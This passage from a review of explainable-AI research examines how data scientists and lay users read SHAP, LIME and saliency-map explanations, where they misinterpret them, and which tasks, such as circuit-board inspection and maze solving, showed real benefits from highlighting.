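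To see how people choose between conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of charts for the same prediction about a criminal defendant. When the charts disagreed, people chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and gradients multiplied by the input 7% of the time. They gave three main reasons:

- One method was better in general, for example because of its theory or because it was newer (33%).
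- One chart matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tables (23%).

None of these reasons involves checking the chart against the model. Choosing by intuition also favours the more plausible chart, which may be less faithful to the model.

Fourteen of the participants had encountered disagreements between attribution methods in their own work. Seven of them had a personal rule for choosing, such as picking a favourite method or the one that was easiest to run. Five had no answer, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 12 of the 14 (86%) used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do.

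### Experts and novices

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists as they used SHAP charts to explore records of the Titanic's passengers. Participants then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74.2% | 80.9% |
| Average confidence (out of 7) | 6.1 | 5.95 |
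| Share of the session spent on the SHAP tutorial | 8.7% | 12.1% |

The experts and novices differed by less than one correct answer, and with so few people that could easily be due to chance. There is no sign that experts read the charts better. Naqvi and colleagues think the novices did well because they studied every chart closely, while the experts skimmed.

The experts started by asking what the data was for, formed hypotheses, and used SHAP as one check among several. Many wrote their own code to confirm what a chart seemed to show, or ignored the chart. Novices built their account of the data around SHAP and treated its output as the truth. One remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, while another correctly read that women were.

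Experts trusted SHAP less, but their distrust was often misplaced. When a chart showed signs that the model had overfitted to a few unusual passengers, several experts blamed SHAP and used it less. Only two recognised that the problem was in the data or the model and that SHAP had helped to reveal it. An expert who blames SHAP for a spike at age 38 will miss the false ages, as will a novice who accepts the spike.

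Expertise therefore seems to protect people from relying too heavily on the tool, but not from drawing wrong conclusions. The evidence is limited. Naqvi and colleagues did not plant faults and count how many each group caught. All the participants were between 21 and 30, so the experts were early in their careers. The researchers separated the groups mainly by an AI literacy test, although they had discarded an earlier round of recruits because most of the high scorers knew much less than their scores implied.

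In the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. These patterns came from unplanned analyses and had exceptions. The spike in the late thirties worried one participant with two months' experience, while another with four years' experience saw nothing wrong with a scrambled chart.

In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), ratings from 10 novices and 10 experts are consistent with this. Novices tended to like the explanations more than experts did (p = 0.08), and experts wanted more detail. The study did not test whether either group could recognise a misleading explanation.

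### Tutorials and redesigned charts

Tutorials alone have not prevented these mistakes. Everyone in both studies by Kaur and colleagues received a tutorial, but few could say what the scores meant. Neither study included a group without a tutorial, so the tutorials may still have helped somewhat.

Okeson and colleagues gave people more than one summary chart. Seven of their developers first saw the usual SHAP ranking, and then also saw columns ranked by the full range of their scores, by the range without the most extreme scores, and by how often each column was among the top three for a person. Five of the seven used differences between the rankings as clues. One traced the high rank of capital gains to a few extreme values, and another found patients with impossibly low blood pressure readings, probably caused by missing or mistyped entries.

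The extra charts also made participants less sure they understood the model, as the researchers had hoped. But everyone saw the new rankings second, so some of the discoveries may have come from more time with the data. Participants also doubted they would have time to compare four rankings at work.

Changing the shape of the chart has achieved less. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested three designs on 546 people with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited from the general public. Each person answered questions about predicted house prices using two of the designs:

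- a plain bar chart
- a waterfall plot, in which each bar starts where the last one ended, so that readers can follow the sum from the baseline to the prediction
- a force plot, which lines up all the bars in a single row, with those that raise the price pushing against those that lower it

People did no better overall with the waterfall plot than with the bar chart, even though many of the questions were about adding up scores. They did worse with the force plot, at least when they saw it first. Neither reversing the reading order of the waterfall plot nor swapping the sides of the force plot notably improved results. People who reported more knowledge of AI scored slightly lower.

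The questions also revealed a misunderstanding that none of the designs corrected. When asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased, 91% said that it would rise or fall, but SHAP scores alone cannot show this. Some people may have relied on common sense, for instance about crime and house prices, but that describes the housing market rather than the model.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a more technical solution, which is to train models so that different attribution methods agree more often. That would spare data scientists some difficult choices, but methods that agree can still mislead them. For example, every method could accurately show that the census model gives 38-year-olds a high chance of a large income.

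Naqvi and colleagues suggest that software should prompt novices to compare SHAP's output with the raw data, and let experts see how SHAP calculated the scores. They have not tested either idea. In the census task, the software could have prompted novices to count the high earners at each age, which would have revealed a suspicious number aged exactly 38.

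## How lay users read attributions, and what they get wrong

Lay users misread attribution charts in some of the same ways as data scientists do, but many hardly read the charts. Those who do look may misjudge how important a highlighted word was to the model, or draw conclusions that the scores do not support. Researchers have tried to correct some of these errors, but have mostly measured whether people understood the display better, not whether they made better decisions.

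### Five seconds per explanation

For *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Laura Spillner and colleagues asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Each participant saw the records of 15 students, including their grades, credits, debts and family background. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then confirmed or changed their answer. Some saw only the suggestion. The rest also saw how much each entry in the record had contributed to it, shown as a bar chart, a written description, or red and green highlighting in the table.

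To identify careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the wrong answer for that student. Of those who had passed a standard attention check, 87% failed this one. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation before giving their final answer.

The hidden instruction probably makes participants look less attentive than they were. It appeared with the easiest student in the set, when every participant had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to study the explanation. Some may also have read the instruction and ignored it because they knew the answer it asked for was wrong.

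Overall, the students took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This usually saves effort and does little harm, but it is a problem when the person and the AI have made the same mistake. An odd-looking explanation could be a useful warning in that case, but people are unlikely to study it.

Participants judged 65.5% of the students correctly before the AI's advice and 72.3% after it. These figures combine all the groups, including the one without explanations, so they do not show whether the explanations helped. The AI judged 11 of the 15 students correctly (73%), so participants would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion.

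Final answers that took less than two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% of those that took more than 20 seconds. Answering quickly probably didn't itself improve accuracy. People were quicker when the AI agreed with them, and that agreement was probably more common for students who were easier to judge.

In a study by Spillner and colleagues, the format of the explanation affected how long people took over their final answer. Compared with seeing the suggestion alone, they took 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times with a bar chart and 4.0 times with a written description. The study was not designed to test a remedy for inattention, and much of the difference may just be the time it takes to read a longer explanation.

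### How important a highlighted word looks

When a display colours words by their scores, readers have to judge importance from the shade. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how well they do this. Fifty online workers each saw 150 short sentences from reviews, with the words in different shades of red. They rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

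The shades were random, so long words were no darker on average than short ones. If people judged only by colour, a word's length would make no difference to its rating. The researchers checked this by fitting a statistical model to about 7,400 ratings. In simplified form, it was

$$\text{perceived importance} = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + u$$

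where each $f$ is a curve that the data determine, and $u$ allows for differences between workers and between sentences, since some people give high ratings to everything. The curve for a factor that people ignore should be flat.

Colour had by far the largest effect on importance ratings, but several other factors also affected them. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise may occur because a longer word has a bigger patch of colour. People also rated a word as less important when other words in the sentence were darker, even if its own shade was the same.

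People also let their own opinions affect their ratings. They rated words with a strongly positive or negative meaning higher than the colour justified. One worker gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they didn't see why punctuation would matter. Another treated a very pale shade as no colour, commenting that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name".

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 English speakers and real scores from Integrated Gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three experiments. A word's position in the sentence affected them only in the German experiment, so the evidence for that effect is much weaker.

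Neighbouring words can also change how important a word looks. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. Sixty-four saw random colours and the other 36 saw SHAP values. With random colours, the first word of a phrase could make the second seem closer to it in importance. In "New York", for example, a dark "New" would tend to make a moderately coloured "York" look more important. Unrelated neighbours had the opposite effect, so a dark word made the one beside it look less important.

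With SHAP values, neighbouring words still affected the ratings. Within a phrase, however, the effect now came from the word on the right, which could raise or lower the rating depending on how dark the rated word was. Jacovi and colleagues did not test a correction, but they question whether software should keep scoring words separately.

Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections in their third experiment. In one, they used the results of the first experiment to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the overrated words paler and the underrated ones darker. In the other, they replaced the colours with a small bar for each word, all with the same width and scale.

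The bars removed the effect of word length. The adjusted colours did not, but they stopped people's ratings from drifting upwards or downwards as they worked through the sentences. Most other biases remained with both methods. Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars to stop people from judging words relative to the rest of the sentence, but the bars did not.

The participants had no decision to make, so at best these corrections improved their comprehension. More accurate perception might not change decisions much anyway. In Lai and Tan's hotel review experiment, even randomly chosen highlights made people follow the AI more often, so part of the effect of highlighting does not depend on reading the shades correctly.

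### The right place and the wrong answer

A person can read a heatmap correctly and still wrongly conclude from it that the model's answer is right. Suppose someone asks a model what colour the umbrella in a photograph is. If the heatmap covers the umbrella, the model has apparently used the right part of the picture, but it may still answer "blue" when the umbrella is green.

*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray et al., 2021) studied how people judge a model that answers questions about photographs. Participants saw a photograph, a question and a map of the areas the model weighted most, then predicted whether the model would answer correctly. A comparison group saw no map. Participants who saw the map expected a correct answer when it covered the relevant area, but their predictions were no more accurate than the comparison group's.

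The bee eater's heatmap had the same weakness, since it covered the bird even though the label was wrong. The result does not hold for every model and map. Müller found one other study of models that answer questions about images in which maps consistently helped people understand what affected the model's performance. In three more, the effect depended on factors such as whether the model was right or how good the map was.

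People may also assume that an area without colour does not matter. Müller cites a study in which experienced chess players tended to miss important features that the map did not highlight. In another study, maps led medical experts to see disease in normal images.

As a remedy, Ray and colleagues propose adding an error map, which highlights areas where the model is likely to go wrong. In the umbrella example, the ordinary map would show that the model had used the umbrella, and the error map would mark the umbrella as something the model often misjudges. They report that the two maps together are more helpful than the ordinary map alone, especially when the model uses the right part of the picture but gives a wrong answer. The aim was to help people predict whether the model would be right. Such predictions could help people decide when to rely on the model, but participants did not use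 it to make a decision of their own.

### Contributions mistaken for causes

Readers can wrongly take a contribution score to show what would happen if a feature changed, or what causes the outcome. As the loan example showed, it is a poor guide to both. To illustrate the first mistake, suppose a model predicts complications after surgery and has learned that both very thin and very heavy patients do badly. If body mass index (BMI) adds 6 points to a severely underweight patient's risk, a reader may wrongly conclude that gaining weight would raise the prediction.

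The second mistake is to treat a feature's effect on the prediction as its effect on the patient. If taking a heart drug adds 5 points to the predicted risk because the patients who take it have heart disease, stopping the drug might lower the predicted risk while making the patient worse.

There is good evidence that lay users infer things from attributions that the attributions do not show. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan et al., 2023) tested whether 200 lay users could tell what an explanation did and did not convey. One test statement was that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. Feature importance does not show whether this is true, but users often drew such conclusions from it, and they were overconfident when they were wrong. In a study by Collaris and colleagues, most people made the same mistake with SHAP charts of house prices.

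The evidence for the second mistake is less direct. In the investment game by Bauer and colleagues, lay people who had seen LIME scores kept giving more weight to a borrower's competitiveness after they no longer had the AI. They had used facts about a model to form beliefs about borrowers. But they may not have believed that competitiveness causes people to default, since a trait can be worth considering without being a cause.

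Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose showing explanations in pairs, so that each covers what the other leaves out. A hospital could put an underweight patient's contribution chart beside a curve of the model's predictions at different BMIs, so the doctor would see that the predicted risk falls as weight increases. The proposal aims to reduce misunderstanding and does not show that the pairs would improve decisions.

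A pair like this wouldn't prevent the second mistake either. Showing the doctor what the model would predict without the heart drug might even encourage it, because the prediction would fall. To avoid the mistake, the doctor needs to know why patients take the drug or have evidence from a trial.

### Feeling that one understands

People often think they understand how something works, such as a bicycle or the tides, until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether SHAP explanations produce the same illusion.

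The participants, most of whom had little practical knowledge of AI, explored a model that predicted the risk of default from seven facts about each loan applicant. A table showed 16 applicants at a time, with red cells for facts that raised the predicted risk and blue cells for facts that lowered it. People could load more applicants or invent one and see the model's prediction. Forty people took part on a video call with a moderator, and another 107 took part online without one.

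Participants then wrote an explanation of how the model worked and took an eight-question test. In six questions, they chose the range in which the model's prediction for an applicant would fall. In the other two, they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Finally, they saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the facts.

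| Average self-rating | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, people answered 2.85 questions correctly with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with about 1.9 expected from random guessing, so they had learned something about the model, but less than they thought.

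Only part of the illusion came from the SHAP table. Online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any SHAP values, higher than their final rating. The average rose by 0.42 after participants saw the table, but some of that increase may have come from having more time with the model. Nobody took the test without seeing the table, so the study cannot show how much people learned from the SHAP values.

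Six participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments show how people fill the gaps between separate explanations. Some assumed that increasing a feature, such as the number of dependants, must always move the prediction in the same direction. When they found applicants who broke the pattern, they called the AI illogical. Others remembered a striking case as a general rule, for example that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk. This rule left out another fact that had affected the prediction, such as the applicant's gender.

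These participants all realised that the facts interacted, but they often overestimated or underestimated how much. SHAP makes this hard to judge because it combines the interactions into a single score for each fact. The same fact can therefore have a strong effect for one applicant and almost none for another, and a reader who has seen only a few applicants cannot know which is typical.

The procedure may also reduce overconfidence. Writing an explanation significantly lowered people's ratings of their own understanding when a moderator was present, but not online, where they also spent less time writing. Taking the test did not lower the ratings in either group, but seeing the results lowered them in both. Most participants said the procedure had helped them assess their understanding.

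Chromik and colleagues suggest that people could go through a procedure like this when they start using an AI system, but they did not test whether it would improve later decisions. A loan officer who has become less confident may check the AI's advice more carefully, or may reject more of it, including correct advice.

### When a longer explanation is more persuasive

Written explanations could leave users with less to interpret themselves. In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik notes that SHAP charts leave the interpretation to the user, and proposes adding written narratives and interactive features. The drop-out experiment used a simple form of written narrative that put the same kind of scores into sentences. People spent longer on these descriptions than on any other format.

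The descriptions did not clearly help people decide when to follow the AI. The table shows how often people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, grouped by whether they had used AI before.

| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All groups, including no explanation | 48% | 34% |
| Written description, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% |
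| Written description, AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, AI experience | 53.0% | 59.0% |

People without AI experience found the written descriptions very persuasive, but they were almost as likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. Among people with AI experience, the gap between the two rates was 14 percentage points, the same as for all participants. With bar charts, people with AI experience switched to wrong answers more often than to right ones.

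Spillner and colleagues only describe these figures and do not test whether the smaller groups differ. The AI was wrong about only four of the 15 students, so one or two misleading cases could have had a large effect. The formats were also tested in two separate rounds. For highlighting and no explanation, the researchers fixed the AI's suggestions in advance and worked out the scores to match. For bar charts and written descriptions, they used a real model and SHAP. The suggestions and scores people saw may therefore explain some of the difference in how persuasive the formats were.

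## Tasks in which highlighting helped

Workers at an electronics factory showed the clearest benefit from heatmaps in a decision task. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran one experiment with workers at a Siemens plant in Switzerland and another with radiologists in the United States. They preregistered both experiments and randomly assigned participants to see an AI's score either alone or with a heatmap, so the comparison isolates the heatmap's effect.

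### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

In the factory, 48 workers approved or rejected 200 circuit boards based on photographs. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing component. The AI gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. Workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. The heatmap highlighted places where the board differed from a faultless one.

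In the medical experiment, 113 radiologists decided whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Seven of the X-rays did. The AI's score worked the same way, with a score below 90 suggesting a lesion.

The table uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items people caught and the share of good items they passed. Someone who approved every board would be right 86% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

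| | Workers: score only | Workers: score and heatmap | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps raised the workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers took about five seconds per board with or without them. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, and 73% of the workers with heatmaps beat it.

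Workers with heatmaps also overruled more of the AI's mistakes, which few attribution displays have achieved. They let about 4 of 130 wrong verdicts stand, compared with about 15 of 110 for workers without heatmaps. The difference is significant, but it depends on very few boards. The AI's published scores imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200.

The heatmaps mainly reduced underreliance, since most of the benefit came on boards the AI had judged correctly. Workers made about 13 mistakes per 200 boards with the score alone and about three with heatmaps. Of the roughly ten mistakes avoided per worker, only about 0.5 were on boards the AI got wrong.

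Workers were not told how accurate the AI was, and telling them might have achieved some of this benefit more simply. Those who saw only the score would have gained seven points by rejecting every board that scored below 90 and approving the rest. In Lai and Tan's hotel review experiment, stating the AI's accuracy helped about as much as highlighting words did.

Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers with no inspection experience. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points (2.8 to 9.7), nearly as much as they had for the factory workers. People evidently did not need expertise to benefit, probably because anyone who looks at the right spot can see that a part is missing.

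With heatmaps, the radiologists' balanced accuracy rose by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3) because their false alarms fell from about 32% of the clear X-rays to about 23%. They found the same share of lesions with and without heatmaps.

Radiologists with heatmaps overruled slightly fewer of the AI's errors, so the gain did not come from catching those errors either. Because the AI was wrong on only five X-rays, that difference may be due to chance. The AI raised false alarms on only three of the 43 clear X-rays, so radiologists could avoid many of their own false alarms by agreeing with it more often.

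The choice of measure also matters here. The radiologists were right on about 79% of the X-rays with heatmaps and 71% without, while the AI alone was right on 90%. However, the AI missed two of the seven lesions, and a missed lesion is usually worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan.

Senoner and colleagues contrast their results with those of Jabbour and colleagues, who found that heatmaps added only 1.5 points to clinicians' accuracy. They suggest that the deliberately biased models in Jabbour's experiment may have reduced clinicians' trust in the AI.

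### Chess puzzles and mushrooms

Chess players can see every piece but may not know which ones matter. *Explain Your Move* (2019) tested saliency maps on 40 players with Elo ratings of 1600 to 2000, roughly the level of a good club player. The players solved 15 puzzles, each shown either without a map or with a map from one of three attribution methods.

Maps from the paper's own method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), helped players most. SARFA aims to highlight only the pieces that matter to the move it explains. Maps from another method often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. The third method highlighted few pieces, and the paper describes its maps as marginally better than no map.

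The players without maps had no help, so the experiment did not compare maps with advice alone. A map made to explain a good move also hints at that move. The differences between the three methods are more informative, because they show that a map can fail by highlighting the wrong pieces.

Leichtmann and colleagues (2023) sent 410 people on a virtual mushroom hunt with an app that identified each mushroom from a photograph. People who saw explanations of the identifications made better decisions about which mushrooms to pick. The explanations combined heatmaps with example images, so the experiment cannot show whether the heatmaps contributed. In the study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, similar examples alone helped people check identifications of everyday objects, but not of dogs.

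### Learning to tell categories apart

Highlights can also be used to teach. Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) taught people difficult visual categories, such as similar species of butterfly. Learners saw an image, guessed its category, and then saw the right answer with the important parts of the image highlighted. On new images without highlights, they did better on average than people taught by existing methods. Pei Wang and Nuno Vasconcelos (2023) also used highlights to teach fine-grained categories and tested learners without highlights.

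Teaching avoids the main problem with AI advice, which is that people overrely on it. The correct label of every training image is already known, so learners never have to decide whether to believe it, and they later make their own decisions without the AI.

But people can also learn the wrong things from attributions. In the lending game by Bauer and colleagues, participants' decisions were still worse after the LIME scores were removed.

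### Mazes with a highlighted path

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. If checking the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will accept the AI's answer. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem.

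In five studies with 731 people, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to that exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small mazes (10 by 10 squares), the highlighted path did not change overreliance, because people could easily solve the maze themselves. It had no clear effect in medium mazes (25 by 25) either. In large mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the highlighted path followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers and were more accurate than people who saw only its answers.

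The other studies varied the cost of checking and the reward for it:

- Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same path but took more effort to follow, and they did not reduce overreliance at all.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, and each met only three wrong answers.
- People followed fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.
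- People would give up more pay to have the path in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

This is good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the explanation was a complete solution, in which an error could be seen as a path through a wall. A heatmap does not usually show so visibly that a label is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that the highlights used in image and text classification give less complete information, and that their theory still needs testing on such highlights. They also designed their explanations to be ideal, which real systems cannot guarantee.

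### When an explanation works as a check

Fok and Weld generalize this idea. They argue that an explanation improves a single decision only as far as it helps a person verify the AI's answer, and that its faithfulness to the model matters much less.

Highlights that look alike can differ in how well they let a reader check an AI's answer. If an AI gives Albert Einstein's birthplace as Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that confirms it, the reader only needs to read that sentence. But when an AI calls a film review positive and highlights some praise, the rest of the review may still be scathing.

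An explanation that allowed perfect checking would be valuable even with a poor AI. Suppose the AI is right with probability $p$, a person working alone is right with probability $h$, and the person accepts the AI's answer whenever it is right and otherwise solves the problem unaided. If the AI is no more likely to be right on the problems this person finds easy, the person's accuracy becomes

$$p + (1-p)h$$

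With an AI that is right only 10% of the time, someone who can check its answers would improve from 80% alone to 82%, or from 50% to 55%. Without a way to check, advice from such an AI would be useless or harmful.

Fok and Weld applied their rule to 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. Explanations never produced that result in the other 24 tasks. In three of those, the person and AI together did do better than either alone, but they also did so without explanations.

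The division is less conclusive than it looks. Fok and Weld made these judgements after the results were known. In one of the five successes, the Quizbowl experiment, the computer would have been more accurate playing alone. None of the five used an ordinary feature attribution. Four used written reasons, and the fifth was the maze experiment.

The rule does help explain why attributions so often fail. A loan officer who correctly sees that the model's prediction rests on a bad reason still has to assess the applicant from scratch, so the display has saved no time. The prediction may also be right despite the bad reason. And nobody can verify in advance whether someone will reoffend or repay a loan, however good the explanation is.

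Checking a highlighted path through a maze can also show that the AI's route fails, because it crosses a wall, without showing which exit is correct. Fok and Weld imagine a harder task, finding the nearest of three exits. They expect that showing a path to the AI's chosen exit would not help, but that showing the shortest paths to all three would.

A heatmap for one label covers only one possible answer. Adding heatmaps for the other labels does not help people check the answer if the maps look alike, as they did in the *HIVE* experiments.

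### Finding, checking and teaching

Müller expected saliency maps to be useful, if at all, only for tasks with particular cognitive demands. The successful experiments suggest three such demands. People may need help finding something they would recognise, checking an answer, or learning what to look for.

The factory experiment fits very well with the idea that highlighting helps people find things. A defect can be a tiny part of a circuit board, and untrained people gained almost as much as experienced ones. The chess results also fit very well, since maps that marked the relevant pieces helped players and maps that marked unrelated pieces confused them. The idea also fits the findings that marked regions helped physicians when the advice was correct and that people noticed planted backgrounds once a map highlighted them.

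The radiologists' results do not fit this explanation, because heatmaps did not help them find more lesions. The radiographers in the experiment by Rainey and colleagues were also searching for something small, and heatmaps did not improve their accuracy. Highlighting can help people find things only if it is usually in the right place, and many of the maps in that experiment may have pointed to the wrong place because the AI was often wrong.

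The maze experiments are the best evidence that highlighting helps by letting people check the AI's answers, because the researchers varied how much effort checking took while keeping the AI's accuracy the same. The circuit-board task fits this explanation only partly. A worker can check a rejection by looking at the highlighted spot to see whether a part is missing, but a map with nothing highlighted does not prove that an approved board is sound.

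The published figures imply that workers with heatmaps caught at least 48 of the 52 defects that the AI's score had missed. Perhaps the heatmap still marked the defect on some boards that scored just above 90, which would have given workers information that was missing from the AI's verdict.

The coloured facts in language models' answers only resembled a check, and students missed more mistakes with them.

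Teaching explains the results of the experiments in which learners later worked without highlights. It probably also explains some of the gains in the study by Colin and colleagues, where maps helped people learn a network's rule for sorting leaves. It does not explain the factory results, because workers could see the heatmaps throughout.

The radiologists and the mushroom pickers fit none of the three well. Most of the radiologists' gain seems to have come from agreeing more often with an AI that rarely raised false alarms. A mushroom in a photograph is already easy to see, and highlighting part of it cannot prove that it is edible. The example images may have helped people compare it with known species.

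### Highlighting without recommending

An algorithm could also point to important facts and leave the answer entirely to the person. Guo and Spiess (2026) model this arrangement mathematically in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. The algorithm sees every feature of a case but can show the person only a few. The person guesses the rest and then decides. The features shown are facts about the case, so the person can verify them and combine them with private knowledge.

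Unlike an attribution, this kind of highlighting does not explain a model's output. The algorithm chooses whichever facts would most improve the person's decision, so the best choice depends on how the person interprets them. Let $X$ be all the features of the case, $I$ the set the algorithm shows, $X_I$ their values, and $\sigma$ the rule for choosing them. A naive reader considers only the facts on the screen:

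$$P(X \mid X_I)$$

A sophisticated reader also knows the rule and considers why the algorithm chose those facts:

$$P(X \mid X_I,\ \sigma(X) = I)$$

For example, suppose loan applicants have either zero or nine missed payments and either zero or one past bankruptcy, and all four combinations are equally common. The algorithm can show the officer only one of the two numbers. It shows the number of bankruptcies if the sum of the two is odd, and the number of missed payments if the sum is even.

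A sophisticated officer can always work out both facts. If the screen shows "no bankruptcies", the total must be odd, so the applicant has nine missed payments. A naive officer who sees this learns nothing about missed payments and guesses the average, 4.5. Over all applicants, the naive officer's average squared error is 10.25. If the algorithm always showed the missed payments, the error would be 0.25.

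A rule designed for naive readers can also fail sophisticated ones. Suppose there are two unrelated facts, each equally likely to be zero or nine. No rule can help a naive reader guess the hidden fact, so the algorithm may as well always show the same one. The average squared error is 20.25 for both kinds of reader. But if the algorithm showed the first fact when the two were equal and the second when they differed, a sophisticated reader would make no errors.

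Despite this, Guo and Spiess favour designing for naive readers. They prove that finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. For naive readers, a computer can try every small set of facts. When yes-or-no features are independent and the aim is to convey the whole case accurately, the best facts to show are those that differ most from what the reader expects.

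A true fact can mislead a naive reader about facts that remain hidden, so showing more is not always better. Suppose an applicant may have a missed payment, a bankruptcy or neither, but never both, and the three possibilities are equally likely. A reader who has seen nothing puts the chance of a bankruptcy at one third, then raises it to one half after seeing "no missed payment". If the applicant has neither, the true fact has made the reader's overall picture less accurate.

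Guo and Spiess tested several rules in a simulation without human participants, using survey data for 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. A statistical formula stood in for a naive reader and estimated each home's market value and other characteristics from the facts shown. With no facts, the formula would have an error of 1.

| Facts shown | Same facts for every home | Each home's most unusual facts | Facts chosen to reduce the error for each home |
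|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.929 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.632 | 0.249 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.460 | 0.160 |
| All 43 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.236 |

Showing ten facts chosen for each home led to a smaller error than showing all 43. When the algorithm could stop once another fact would increase the error, it showed a median of 25 facts and reduced the error to 0.132.

These gains are probably far larger than a real tool could achieve, because the algorithm used the market value each owner had reported to choose the facts in the last column. It could not show that value, but it could select facts that pushed the reader's estimate towards it. A tool for valuing homes would not have the value in advance. The rule that showed each home's most unusual facts did not use the value, and it did worse than showing the same well-chosen facts for every home.

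Real readers may also be neither naive nor sophisticated in the model's sense. Experiments that showed people highlights without a recommendation have had mixed results. The SARFA maps helped chess players, but blue highlights barely helped people spot fake hotel reviews, and heatmaps shown before the AI's answer did not help radiographers overall. None of the highlighted facts were chosen based on what the reader would otherwise have assumed, so these experiments do not test the model's main idea.
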